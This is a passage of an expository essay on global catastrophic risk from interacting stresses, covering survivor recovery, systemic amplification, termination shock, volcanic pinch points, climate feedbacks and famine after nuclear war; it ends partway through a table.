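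### Whether survivors would recover

A collapse could become an existential catastrophe by leading to extinction or by never ending. Extinction is much harder to cause than permanent collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. He calls this "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

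If 99.9999% of people died, about 8,000 would remain. Conservation biologists usually estimate that a species needs between a few hundred and several thousand members to persist, so 8,000 people might be enough if they lived near one another. They might be too few if they were scattered across the world in groups of twenty, because each group could lose its last fertile woman or its only competent farmer through bad luck.

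Other species have died out through combinations of stresses. In the worst mass extinction on record, about 252 million years ago, the climate warmed while the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen. The asteroid that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs hit an environment that huge volcanic eruptions had already damaged. These cases show that stresses can be deadlier together than apart, but none of these stresses was ordinary. Humans can also store food, move to another continent and identify what is killing them.

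Epidemics after European contact came closer to destroying whole human populations. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Indigenous peoples survived, but conquest kept them from rebuilding on their own terms.

A permanent collapse is easier to imagine. In Bostrom's example, the survivors run short of fuel and metals. People built the first steam engines beside coal near the surface, but survivors might have to start with coal that only modern machinery can extract. They might also lose the knowledge needed to rebuild. A computer-chip factory depends on thousands of specialists, and a generation that spent all its time growing food would have no reason to train any. Books would help only where people could still read them and had the tools they describe. Some past collapses ended the use of writing and certain technologies.

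However, survivors would have a head start over the people who first built cities. Ruins would contain enormous quantities of refined metal, and charcoal, wood and running water could replace coal for many purposes. People farmed for thousands of years before they used fossil fuels on a large scale, and hundreds of millions of people know how to farm today. Survivors would also already know that germs cause disease and that electricity is possible.

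Much of a past society often survived its collapse. Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000 and now has 2.8 million. About 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire. By contrast, Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi with more than 10,000 inhabitants at its height, emptied in less than two centuries, and nobody rebuilt it, though much of its culture lived on in other communities. But these societies had intact neighbours, and after a global collapse there might be none.

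The survivors would also have plenty of time to recover. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. At that rate, the chance of extinction during a 10,000-year recovery would be at most about 1.1%. Baum objected that the estimate leaves out how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Survivors of a collapse would have fewer of those weaknesses, but they might face a damaged climate or engineered diseases that their ancestors never encountered.

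Recovery therefore seems more likely than extinction, but no one knows how likely survivors would be to rebuild an industrial society. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists several studies of the factors that might determine which outcome occurs.

### Whether indirect paths are likelier

Liu and colleagues write that indirect paths to an existential outcome are "potentially more likely" than direct ones, but they offer no estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh collected experts' estimates for many hazards but gives none for a collapse through interacting stresses because, he explains, such scenarios are too complex to be assigned a robust probability. Neither Ord's table nor the 2008 conference survey includes them. Futurism's *Rude Awakening* quotes Kemp as telling the *Guardian* that "self-termination is most likely", but he gave no date, and the remark can't be compared with Ord's figures.

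The existential risk from a global collapse is the chance of a collapse multiplied by the chance that it leads to extinction or never ends. Suppose the chance of a collapse this century is 10%. If humanity never recovered from 1% of such collapses, the existential risk would be 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. If it never recovered from 30%, the risk would be 3%, close to his figure for engineered pandemics. The risk would match his figure for unaligned AI only if humanity never recovered from any of them. These inputs are invented, but the risk depends as much on the prospects for recovery as on the chance of collapse.

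The comparison also depends on what counts as an indirect path. Cooke imagines terrorists, radicalised by climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation, who want to wipe out humanity for the sake of the environment. They release several engineered viruses, and humanity dies out largely because dysfunctional governments respond badly. Cooke asks whether this would be "extinction from synthetic biology". Ord could reasonably count it as an engineered pandemic, while Liu and colleagues could just as reasonably attribute it to the failures of society.

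Indirect paths are more likely almost by definition if "indirect" covers every catastrophe with important social causes, since even a nuclear war begins with a political failure. The claim is more interesting but much harder to defend if the term covers only catastrophes without any very large hazard. The broad version would also win over few sceptics, who could accept it and keep working on viruses and warheads as before.

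In 2018, Kareiva and Carranza noted growing scepticism about the evidence that biodiversity loss threatens human existence. They thought civilisation would survive unless something extreme happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. But they argued that the greatest existential risk comes from connections between stresses and from how people respond to environmental shocks. A process that is unlikely to cause extinction on its own can therefore still contribute to a larger danger, though this does not show how large that danger is.

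### Sexy and unsexy risks

Kuhlemann (2019) argues in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* that researchers have given slow, interconnected dangers less attention because of cognitive biases, complexity and an overconfident failure of imagination. She divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones, a distinction she presented at the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. Cooke summarises three differences between the two kinds.

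| "Sexy" risks | "Unsexy" risks |
|---|---|
| Belong clearly to existing disciplines, as asteroids belong to astronomy | Cut across disciplines, so no existing institution can handle them alone |
| Break out within hours or a few years | Build up gradually, while people's idea of what is normal shifts |
| Involve advanced technology as the cause, the cure or both | Come mainly from human behaviour, and may require radical social change |

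In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann argued that "sexy" risks get more resources and airtime than "unsexy" ones, although the unsexy ones may be far more urgent. A hostile AI takeover is a sexy risk, and climate change is an unsexy one.

CSER's bibliography gives her explanation some support, because its volunteers agreed more readily about AI than about system failure. But they also agreed readily about climate change, which suggests that an unsexy risk can become well known once scientists have measured it for several decades.

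Kuhlemann's main example, overpopulation, is more doubtful. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak and begin to fall this century. A population could still do lasting damage before it peaked, but the danger would then depend on how much people consumed as well as how many there were.

Unsexy risks differ from boring apocalypses. Kuhlemann classifies risks as sexy or unsexy by how they look to the people who might study them, and an unsexy risk need not threaten human existence. She questions whether existential risks are dramatically more pressing than other global catastrophic risks. Liu and colleagues focus on existential outcomes and how they might come about. A boring apocalypse could also include a sexy risk as one stage, for instance if decades of political decline ended in a nuclear war that an earlier generation would have avoided.

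Neglect is a good reason to study a danger because the first few researchers may learn a lot, but neglect is not evidence that the danger is probable.

### Success against single hazards

Liu and colleagues warn that defeating pandemics or preventing nuclear war would be a historic achievement, but a hollow one if social strife or the collapse of ecosystems destroyed humanity a few decades later.

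Nobody knows the probabilities needed to work out how much removing single hazards would reduce existential risk. If single hazards accounted for 15 percentage points of the risk and indirect paths for one, removing the hazards would eliminate most of the risk, but if the figures were reversed, it would eliminate very little.

"Hollow" also seems too strong. People would gain a great deal from those extra decades and could use the time to repair their institutions. Removing a hazard can also remove an indirect cause of collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Governments might, for example, lack the resources to deflect an asteroid.

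Kemp has a better argument against dealing with hazards one at a time. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 by 2023. This was a great success for diplomacy, but it did not stop countries from starting new arms races in drones and algorithms. As long as the reasons for competition remain, people will keep creating new hazards. This argument holds even if indirect paths are no likelier than direct ones, so it should also appeal to someone who worries mostly about weapons. Its practical weakness is that Kemp traces the competition to basic human psychology and the conditions that let that psychology shape the world, which no treaty can change as easily as it can limit warheads.

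The warning about false security applies more to politicians than to researchers. Liu and colleagues expect academics to keep looking for new dangers because journals reward new findings. But a government that dislikes costly reforms might pay for vaccine factories or technical research on AI safety and then consider the problem solved. They give no example of a government doing this with an existential risk. The closest parallel is that people build more behind a levee after it is strengthened. A government could become just as overconfident after a successful programme to strengthen society as a whole.

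## How connected systems enlarge a shock

A boring apocalypse needs some process that turns ordinary failures into a global disaster. Liu and colleagues listed the weaknesses that would make this possible but said less about the process. Arnscheidt and colleagues tried to describe it using research on how disruption spreads through connected systems. Most of that research had dealt with smaller disasters.

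### The four parts of the framework

Arnscheidt and colleagues divide the contributions to global catastrophic risk into hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a hazard, once it strikes, causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. Latent risk is risk that people create now but stays dormant until the world enters a particular state.

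Amplification is easy to confuse with vulnerability, which is a property a system has even without a shock. A dry forest is vulnerable to fire all summer, even if no fire starts. Amplification begins only when a fire starts and spreads from tree to tree. Foresters can clear dead wood in spring to reduce the forest's vulnerability, or cut a firebreak during the fire to stop the amplification.

The framework's main claim is that people produce most global catastrophic risk within the global system, through nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, for example. Asteroids are an exception because they come from outside the system.

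Arnscheidt and colleagues explain this partly by selection among individual companies and states. Markets reward companies that make money, and rivalry rewards states that gain power, whether or not their behaviour is good for everyone else. An oil company that stopped drilling would lose its profits, and a competitor could take its customers. Oil companies can therefore produce a dangerous climate together even if none of them wants one.

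### Feedback and the ball in the valley

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change in a system act back on that system. Stabilising feedback counteracts the change. If wheat becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, farmers plant more, and the price falls again. Destabilising feedback adds to the change. If governments respond to scarce wheat by banning exports, the world price rises further, which may frighten other governments into banning exports too.

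Mathematicians call stabilising feedback negative and destabilising feedback positive, but either can be good or bad. Subsidies and lobbying, for instance, help keep the fossil fuel industry stable, which makes it harder to replace.

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the global system as a ball in a valley. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and the slopes represent stabilising feedback. A small shock pushes the ball up one side, and it rolls back. A larger shock only has to push it over the ridge, because destabilising feedback then carries it down into the next valley, which might represent a world that can no longer feed most people. Removing the shock afterwards doesn't bring the ball back.

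A system is more vulnerable if the first valley is shallow, because a small shock can then push it over the ridge. It is also more vulnerable if the far side of the ridge is steep, which leaves people little time to intervene, or if the second valley represents a very bad state, which makes the damage worse. Grain reserves would deepen the first valley, an agreement against export bans would make the far slope gentler, and the ability to farm without imported fertiliser would make the second valley less deadly.

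The picture also shows how slow decline can make a shock more dangerous. If the ridge is five metres high and a shock lifts the ball by three, the ball rolls back. If debt and soil erosion then lower the ridge to two metres over several decades, the same shock carries the ball across. Studying only the shock would not explain the difference.

Arnscheidt and colleagues call the picture greatly simplified. The world can change in many directions at once, and a shock can be amplified without a ridge, since two hazards may do more damage together than they would separately. Nobody has measured the height of the ridge for the global system, or shown that there is only one. The picture explains how a modest shock could cause a collapse, but it gives no reason to think that a collapse is close.

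### Three trends that may raise vulnerability

Arnscheidt and colleagues see signs that the world is becoming more vulnerable to global catastrophe, and give three main reasons.

One factor is greater connection, which gives a local failure more ways to spread. International trade in food has grown substantially, and the number of air passengers rose from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Networks tend to develop hubs even if nobody plans them, because new links usually go to places that already have many. Some of these hubs are close to volcanoes.

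The world has also lost diversity. Food production relies increasingly on a few staple grains, a few large companies and a few exporting countries. Recovery depends most on "response diversity", the variety of ways a system's parts react to a disturbance. Growing two crops that both fail in hot weather protects a farmer against heat little better than growing only one of them. Adding a crop that tolerates heat would help much more, even if it yielded less in a normal year.

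The last trend is dependence on technology that no single person fully understands. New crop varieties, manufactured fertiliser and machinery greatly increased harvests during the twentieth century, and most people now need these technologies to survive. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect AI to deepen this dependence in farming. Returning to older methods may be impossible, because people scrap old equipment and forget how to use it.

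All three trends share an economic cause. A company that keeps spare stock pays for it every year, while much of the benefit goes to other people in a rare emergency. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) describes a related trade-off between efficiency and adaptability. Factory workers who all serve one assembly line can make a great many identical cars but little else, whereas the same workers working separately can make many different things but only a few of each.

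The trade-off is strict only for a fixed set of workers and machines. As Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note, a factory that buys more machinery may be able to make more goods and more kinds of goods. A growing economy could likewise become both more efficient and more resilient, if somebody paid for the resilience.

### The tied ladders

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also devised the thought experiment that Arnscheidt and colleagues use to explain the danger of connection. A hundred ladders lean against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. Connection reduces the average loss here, whereas it left the average number of collapses unchanged in the earlier example of ten societies.

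The numbers below are not from the original. They are purely illustrative, and assume that tied ladders either all stand or all fall.

| | 100 free ladders | 100 tied ladders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any given ladder falls | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average number that fall | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that none fall | 13% | 99.5% |
| Chance that all fall | about 1 in 10<sup>170</sup> | 1 in 200 |

On average, tying the ladders together prevents three-quarters of the losses. Tying them is a bad idea only if losing a hundred ladders at once is more than four times as bad as losing a hundred one at a time. That seems unlikely for ladders, but it could easily be true for societies, because a country with a famine can get help from its neighbours only if they still have food. Whether connection is worth the risk therefore depends on how much harder recovery is when everyone is in trouble at once.

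The example also shows why experience can mislead. Over fifty windy days with these chances on each day, someone watching the free ladders would see about a hundred falls, while someone watching the tied ladders would have a 78% chance of seeing none and might conclude that the rope had solved the problem. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that standard statistics can badly underestimate the chance of extreme events in connected systems for this reason. The same difficulty affects anyone who claims that the danger is growing, since they would expect a long calm whether they were right or wrong.

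Real connections between systems are less rigid than the rope in the ladder analogy. Governments can close airports, banks can stop lending to a failing bank, and a network can lose some parts while the rest keep working. How much of the world would fail together depends on the particular networks, so it can't be inferred from the analogy.

### The Suez blockage

On 23 March 2021, the *Ever Given*, a container ship 400 metres long, ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the accident as a clear example of amplification. According to *Event*, a case note from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the main cause was the size of the ship and its high stack of containers, which caught the wind. A sandstorm and the narrowness of the canal also contributed. The ship's size also illustrates the preference for efficiency, since very large ships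 carry goods cheaply as long as none gets stuck.

The direct damage was slight, but about 13% of world trade passes through the canal. In Trade Finance Global's *Suez is not the only block to global trade*, the economist Ana Boata estimated that the blockage could cost world trade $6–10 billion a day. The same article cites an estimate from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List that $9 billion in goods was disrupted each day. Most of those goods were delayed rather than lost, so their value doesn't measure the losses. The shipping company Maersk Line lost nearly $89 million, according to the University of Gothenburg's *The cost of the Suez Canal blockage*.

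Boata's range comes to $36–60 billion for the six days, or roughly 0.2% of a year's world trade in goods. That is a large loss from one ship's steering error, but the world economy soon recovered. Xataka On's *The Ever Given Blockage Was a Multi-Billion Dollar Disaster* reports that 422 ships were waiting when the canal reopened. The canal then handled about 100 ships a day instead of 50, and the queue cleared in about a week.

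The global system recovered from the Suez blockage. Ships could wait or sail around Africa, and salvage crews could concentrate on one problem while other systems still worked. A global collapse would require failures that made one another worse and also disabled the people who would normally repair them, which did not happen at Suez. The blockage is good evidence that a small accident can cause losses far beyond its direct damage, but weak evidence that such an accident could bring down the global system. It is also a selected case, because ships that run aground without disrupting anything get little attention.

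### Latent risk and termination shock

The standard example of latent risk is the termination shock that could follow solar geoengineering. Aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to cool the planet. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) explains that this would only mask the warming caused by greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the particles fall out within a year or two. If the spraying suddenly stopped for good, the masked warming would return over about a decade, according to SRM360, a website about these methods.

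Starting the programme would create the risk, but nobody would feel its effects while the aircraft kept flying. In the valley picture, the ball stays where it is while somebody digs a deep pit on the other side of the ridge.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that people have exaggerated this danger. A termination shock would occur only if geoengineering had been masking a lot of warming, stopped suddenly and stayed off for a long time. Climate models suggest that about half of the eventual warming would arrive within ten years. Ending a programme that masked 0.4°C of warming would therefore add about 0.2°C in a decade, roughly the fastest warming expected under an optimistic emissions scenario. Smaller programmes would carry little latent risk.

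A large programme would also leave time for repairs. About 92% of the particles would remain after a month, and it would take over eight months for half to disappear. If governments resumed spraying within a few months, temperatures would barely have risen. Parker and Irvine estimate that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run, which several countries could afford. They think that if spare aircraft were kept in different places, only the most extreme catastrophes could stop the programme for long enough to matter.

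Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, agree that the danger is limited to very large disasters and to programmes that mask a great deal of warming. Disasters of that size are the ones that concern researchers on global catastrophic risk. A nuclear war, for example, could destroy the aircraft used in such a programme and leave governments unable to replace them for years. Survivors would then face rapid warming as well. Kemp later helped write the 2025 framework, which uses the same example.

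Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would restart the programme just because it was cheap. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost no more than $120 billion, yet production remained too low. The comparison is fair, although a country that already owned the aircraft would find it easier to act than one that had to build vaccine factories.

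A longer commitment also gives a war more time to interrupt it. Parker and Irvine calculate that a safe phase-out, at 0.2°C per decade, would take fifty years for each degree of cooling. Tang and Kemp cite a modelled estimate of 0.9% a year for the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which amounts to 36% over fifty years. This is one of only a few estimates, and the war might spare some of the aircraft, but the risk would be worrying even at a much lower rate.

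The dispute continues in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model that treats masked warming as a debt that falls due when spraying stops. Losses rise faster than the debt. The model assumes that nobody ever resumes spraying, an assumption Parker and Irvine reject.

Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that one could describe latent risk as hazards and vulnerabilities that interact over time. They keep the separate term because it draws attention to choices that look safe when people make them. One such choice is burning the coal and oil that survivors of a collapse might need to rebuild.

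### Normal accidents and the fragile world

Termination shock would follow from one deliberate project, but the sociologist Charles Perrow was more interested in accidents that nobody could trace to a single bad decision. He called them "normal accidents" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually in systems that are complex, so that small faults can combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening, so they cut the supply of emergency cooling water.

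Tang and Kemp apply Perrow's idea to geoengineering, which would couple the climate tightly to the world economy. Under Perrow's idea, complex systems can still become safer as they grow. Flying is far safer than it was in the 1950s, even though commercial aircraft are far more complex, partly because investigators study each crash and airlines change their practices, a kind of learning that would be impossible after a global collapse.

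Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) argues that civilisation could fail without drawing a black ball, because useful technologies may together make it too fragile. Under this hypothesis, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain if technological development continues indefinitely.

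The argument begins with simple arithmetic. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability F<sub>i</sub>, the chance that the system fails is:

> 1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − F<sub>N</sub>)

If a system needs all its parts to work and each has a 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 10% chance of failing with ten parts and about a 63% chance with a hundred. In Manheim's example, a traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left.

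If each of the hundred parts has a backup that also fails 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, and the chance that the whole system fails drops from 63% to about 1%. This works only if the backup and the original fail independently. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers that had used several suppliers of metallic paint to protect themselves discovered that all of those suppliers bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

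Manheim adds that such failures must meet further conditions to end in collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler methods. Failures must be rare enough that people keep adding complexity well past the point where they could replace it. The failures must also spread from one system to another or have a common cause. Moderate investment in safety could make matters worse, because fewer small failures would mean fewer warnings.

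According to Manheim, the hypothesis would fail if new technologies made every critical system more robust, if society became so rich that it could easily afford robustness, or if engineers learned to find hidden weaknesses reliably. People have already built resilience into complex computer networks, although mainly against the faults they expect.

The weakest part of the hypothesis is the word "indefinitely". Even if fragility never increased, a constant 0.1% yearly risk would make collapse more than 99% likely within 5,000 years. Policymakers need to know whether the yearly risk is rising and how fast, but Manheim estimates neither. The paper gives good reasons to look for shared suppliers and lost skills, but much less reason to think that collapse is inevitable.

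### Stresses, triggers and crises

One of the two major limits Arnscheidt and colleagues name in their own framework is that talk of "the global system" can hide who is responsible. They note that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels and cement, that nine states have nuclear weapons, and that a handful of companies lead the development of AI. If the risk is attributed to "the system", no particular company or state has to change. They say they don't intend to excuse anyone, but a reader who learns only that risk "emerges" from many interactions might not think to ask who profits from it.

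The other limit is that the framework handles slow, interacting hazards badly. It starts from a hazard, such as an asteroid, that occurs with some probability and then affects a vulnerable system. Soil erosion, debt and political decline don't fit this description well because they develop over decades with no clear moment of impact, and each can be a cause of the others.

For such cases, Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend a model that Michael Lawrence and colleagues published in 2024 to explain "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. In this model, stresses are slow pressures that make the valley shallower. A trigger is a fast event that pushes the ball out of it. The crisis is the harmful, unstable period before the ball settles in the old valley or a new one.

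Lawrence and colleagues use the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Stresses had built up for years as banks traded investments that few people understood and became more dependent on one another. The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger, and a series of defaults followed. The crisis ended when central banks rescued large commercial banks and lent enormous sums, after which the world economy settled into a long period of slow growth.

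The model can also connect several systems. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed acted as a trigger in both the energy and food systems. A crisis in one system can also add to the stresses in another, as Covid-19 did by increasing inequality. Connecting systems makes it easier to describe a boring apocalypse, because no single event has to count as the hazard.

Stresses are much easier to identify after a crisis than before one. High debts, political quarrels and expensive food occur somewhere in almost any year, and most years pass without a global crisis. Lawrence and colleagues accept that the links between crises remain poorly understood, and call for methods that separate real causes from coincidence. A polycrisis need not be a global catastrophe in the sense of killing 10% of humanity. The crises they describe have been serious, but far smaller.

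A crisis can end in a stable system that is itself harmful. Lawrence and colleagues observe that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries because they were stable.

### Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that their three trends make the worst outcomes more likely and more severe, but they accept that all three bring large benefits and probably help against smaller shocks. The benefits of connection and wealth are easier to measure than the dangers. Trade can prevent a bad harvest from becoming a famine, and rich countries can afford hospitals, reserves and early warnings. Vulnerability to ordinary disasters has fallen, according to the Sendai Framework.

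Both could be true, as they are for the tied ladders. But vulnerability to ordinary disasters would also fall if wealth were making the world safer against disasters of every size. The argument that the worst outcomes are becoming more likely is based mainly on theories of how networks behave and on failures much smaller than a collapse.

Speaking of vulnerability in general is also a problem, because Arnscheidt and colleagues define a system as vulnerable to a particular hazard or combination of hazards. Air travel makes the world more vulnerable to a new virus, while the exchange of vaccines makes it less so. Trade protects a country from a local drought but exposes it to the closure of a foreign port. Anyone who says that overall vulnerability has risen has to decide how much weight to give each hazard, which depends partly on how likely it is. The theory therefore still needs a list of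 hazards, although it was meant to look beyond such lists.

The case for making connections safer is stronger than the case that vulnerability has risen overall. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest backups for critical infrastructure, a greater variety of possible responses, and networks made of separate modules that can keep working when others fail. If the hundred ladders were tied in ten groups of ten, and each group had a 1% chance of falling, one ladder would fall on average, half as many as if none were tied. The chance of losing all hundred would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and most of the rope's benefit would remain. But this calculation assumes that the groups fall independently, and a single storm could bring down all ten.

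## What studies of volcanoes, climate, food and pandemics found

Much of the case for the system-centred view rests on theory and on small disasters such as the Suez blockage, but researchers have also applied it to particular dangers. A few of their studies measure what happened in a real disaster, others model one that has never happened, and several only argue that a chain of failures is possible. The most detailed numbers come from models of the food supply after enormous shocks. There is less evidence about moderate shocks, which matter most to the idea of a boring apocalypse.

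### Moderate eruptions near busy routes

Volcanologists rate eruptions from 0 to 8 on the volcanic explosivity index (VEI). Above the lowest levels, each step up means about ten times as much erupted material. Earlier research on global catastrophe concentrated on eruptions of VEI 7 or 8, such as Tambora in 1815, whose sulphur cooled the planet and ruined crops across Europe. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that eruptions of VEI 3 to 6 could also set off a global catastrophe, because cables, shipping lanes and flight paths now cluster near some active volcanoes, in places they call "pinch points".

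According to PreventionWeb, the researchers started with the choke points of world shipping, then considered air routes, cables and manufacturing hubs, and looked for active volcanoes nearby. They found seven pinch points.

| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group, on the edge of Taipei | The port and power supply that the chip maker TSMC relies on |
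| Chinese–North Korean border | Paektu | Flights between Seoul and Japan, and shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Taal and others | At least 17 submarine cables and a major shipping route |
| Strait of Malacca | Merapi, Sinabung, Toba | A route for 40% of world trade, and flights around Singapore |
| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Cables, ports and access to the Suez Canal |
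| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Glacier Peak, Baker | Airports and seaports around Seattle |

The best evidence for the argument is a comparison of two eruptions. In 2010, Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland (VEI 4) sent ash towards Europe, and the closure of European airspace cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines (VEI 6) was about a hundred times larger, but Mani and colleagues put its economic impact at only $740 million in 2021 prices. The smaller eruption cost nearly seven times as much. However, the two figures may not cover the same kinds of loss. The first estimates global losses from the flight restrictions, and if the second counts mainly local damage, the true gap is smaller.

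Their evidence on cables comes from a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Taiwan in 2006, which set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to finish the repairs. Volcanoes can also set off underwater landslides. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* (2025) describes how eruptions have damaged power, water and communications on land many times. The after-effects of an eruption can wreck repaired equipment months or years later.

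Mani and colleagues took their largest loss estimates from a 2018 report by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. A VEI 6 eruption at Merapi, in Java, could close the airspace of Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore and reduce world output by up to $2.51 trillion over five years. One at Mount Rainier, near Seattle, could reduce it by up to $7.63 trillion. The world produces very roughly $450 trillion of goods and services in five years, so even the larger loss is less than 2% of the total.

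Mani and colleagues also put the cost of the Suez blockage at $6–10 billion a week, but the article in Trade Finance Global gave the same range per day. If the weekly figure is right, the six-day blockage cost about $5–9 billion, a seventh of the earlier estimate.

In CSER's announcement of the paper, Mani said that smaller eruptions interacting with critical systems were a more probable route to catastrophe than colossal ones. The paper gives no probabilities to support this. Smaller eruptions are more frequent, but the comparison also depends on how likely each kind is to cause a catastrophe. If smaller eruptions happened a hundred times as often but each was ten thousand times less likely to cause a global catastrophe, they would contribute a hundredth as much risk.

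Mani and colleagues also do not show how a long halt in Taiwan's chip production could kill 10% of humanity, though it would hurt industries everywhere because TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. Their practical advice doesn't depend on showing this. Nobody can prevent a super-eruption, but governments and companies can map which systems would fail after a moderate eruption and build alternatives.

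### Climate change and the "death spiral"

Climate change affects many systems at once over decades, so it is harder to describe as a single chain of events. Sundaram and Mani cite SJ Beard and colleagues, who in 2021 applied Avin's critical-systems scheme and Liu's categories of vulnerability to climate change. Earlier assessments had mostly considered temperature, sea level and direct effects on human health, such as how much heat people can survive. The scheme led Beard's group to consider food and politics too, and how failures in them might damage nature in turn.

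They called the result a "global systems death spiral". Climate change harms ecosystems, and the loss of fertile soil and pollinating insects reduces harvests. Food shortages then make conflict and state failure more likely. Conflict damages ecosystems further, partly because governments stop monitoring them and enforcing property rights, and the cycle repeats.

Some of the links have stronger evidence than others. Political instability is among the most important drivers of biodiversity loss. Studies of climate and conflict have had mixed results. Extreme weather appears to affect violence more than long-term climate trends do, and climate appears to affect small-scale violence more than international war.

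Whether the decline levels off depends on the strength of the links. Suppose a 10% loss of ecosystems causes hunger and conflict, which lead to a further loss of 3%. If each round is three-tenths the size of the last, the total loss settles at about 14%. If the further loss were 11% instead, and later rounds grew in the same proportion, the decline would continue until something else stopped it. Beard's group described the loop to illustrate their framework and argued that a spiral could happen, but they did not estimate the loop's strength.

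Critics thought the danger to food was overstated. In typical estimates, 5°C of warming causes losses of up to about 20% in major crops, while some projections show yields rising by 25–150% by 2050 as farming improves. Beard's group replied that they were worried about sudden disruptions as well as average harvests. Both sides could be right about yields and still disagree about whether climate change should be a priority.

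*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the 25% threshold for a global catastrophe, added "response" to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Response covers reactions such as export bans that make a food shortage worse. The paper also discussed latent risk, such as damage from climate change that people can manage in stable times but that might prevent the survivors of a nuclear war from recovering.

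The paper's most concrete result is a map of where extreme heat and fragile states may coincide. Using climate models and a medium-high path for emissions and population growth, Kemp and colleagues projected that about 2 billion people would live in areas with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. They compared these areas with an index of state fragility and found that many of the most fragile states lie in the areas projected to become hottest. They note that the index measures current fragility, and a state could become much stronger in fifty years. The map also doesn't show how many of those states would fail.

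Kemp and colleagues present the paper as a research agenda. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, point to one attempt to fill this gap, by Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood, which they describe as an empirical assessment of a single cascade. It used 41 studies to map links between climate change, food insecurity, and deaths, conflict and emigration. Such a map can show which links have supporting evidence, but not how likely the whole chain is to occur.

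### Food after a nuclear war

The food supply is easier to model because researchers can count calories. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses a disagreement between Lili Xia's and Jon Reisner's research teams over soot from nuclear war. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight around the world for years.

In 2022, Xia's team published estimates of the famine that six possible wars, each lasting a week, could cause. The team simulated the soot's effects with a climate model, then used the changes in temperature, sunlight and rain in models of four major crops and of ocean fishing. With the smallest amount of soot, 5 million tonnes, calories from the crops fell by 7% over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes they fell by up to 50%, and with 150 million tonnes by about 90% three to four years after the war.

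To estimate deaths from the size of harvests, the researchers assumed that countries had used up their stored food, all international food trade had stopped, and people ate half of the grain normally fed to animals. They also assumed that each country gave as many people as possible just enough food to survive and gave the rest nothing. The table shows four of the six wars. The first three are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China. The final column uses the 2010 population of the countries in the model, 6.7 billion.

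| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Direct deaths | Without food after two years | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
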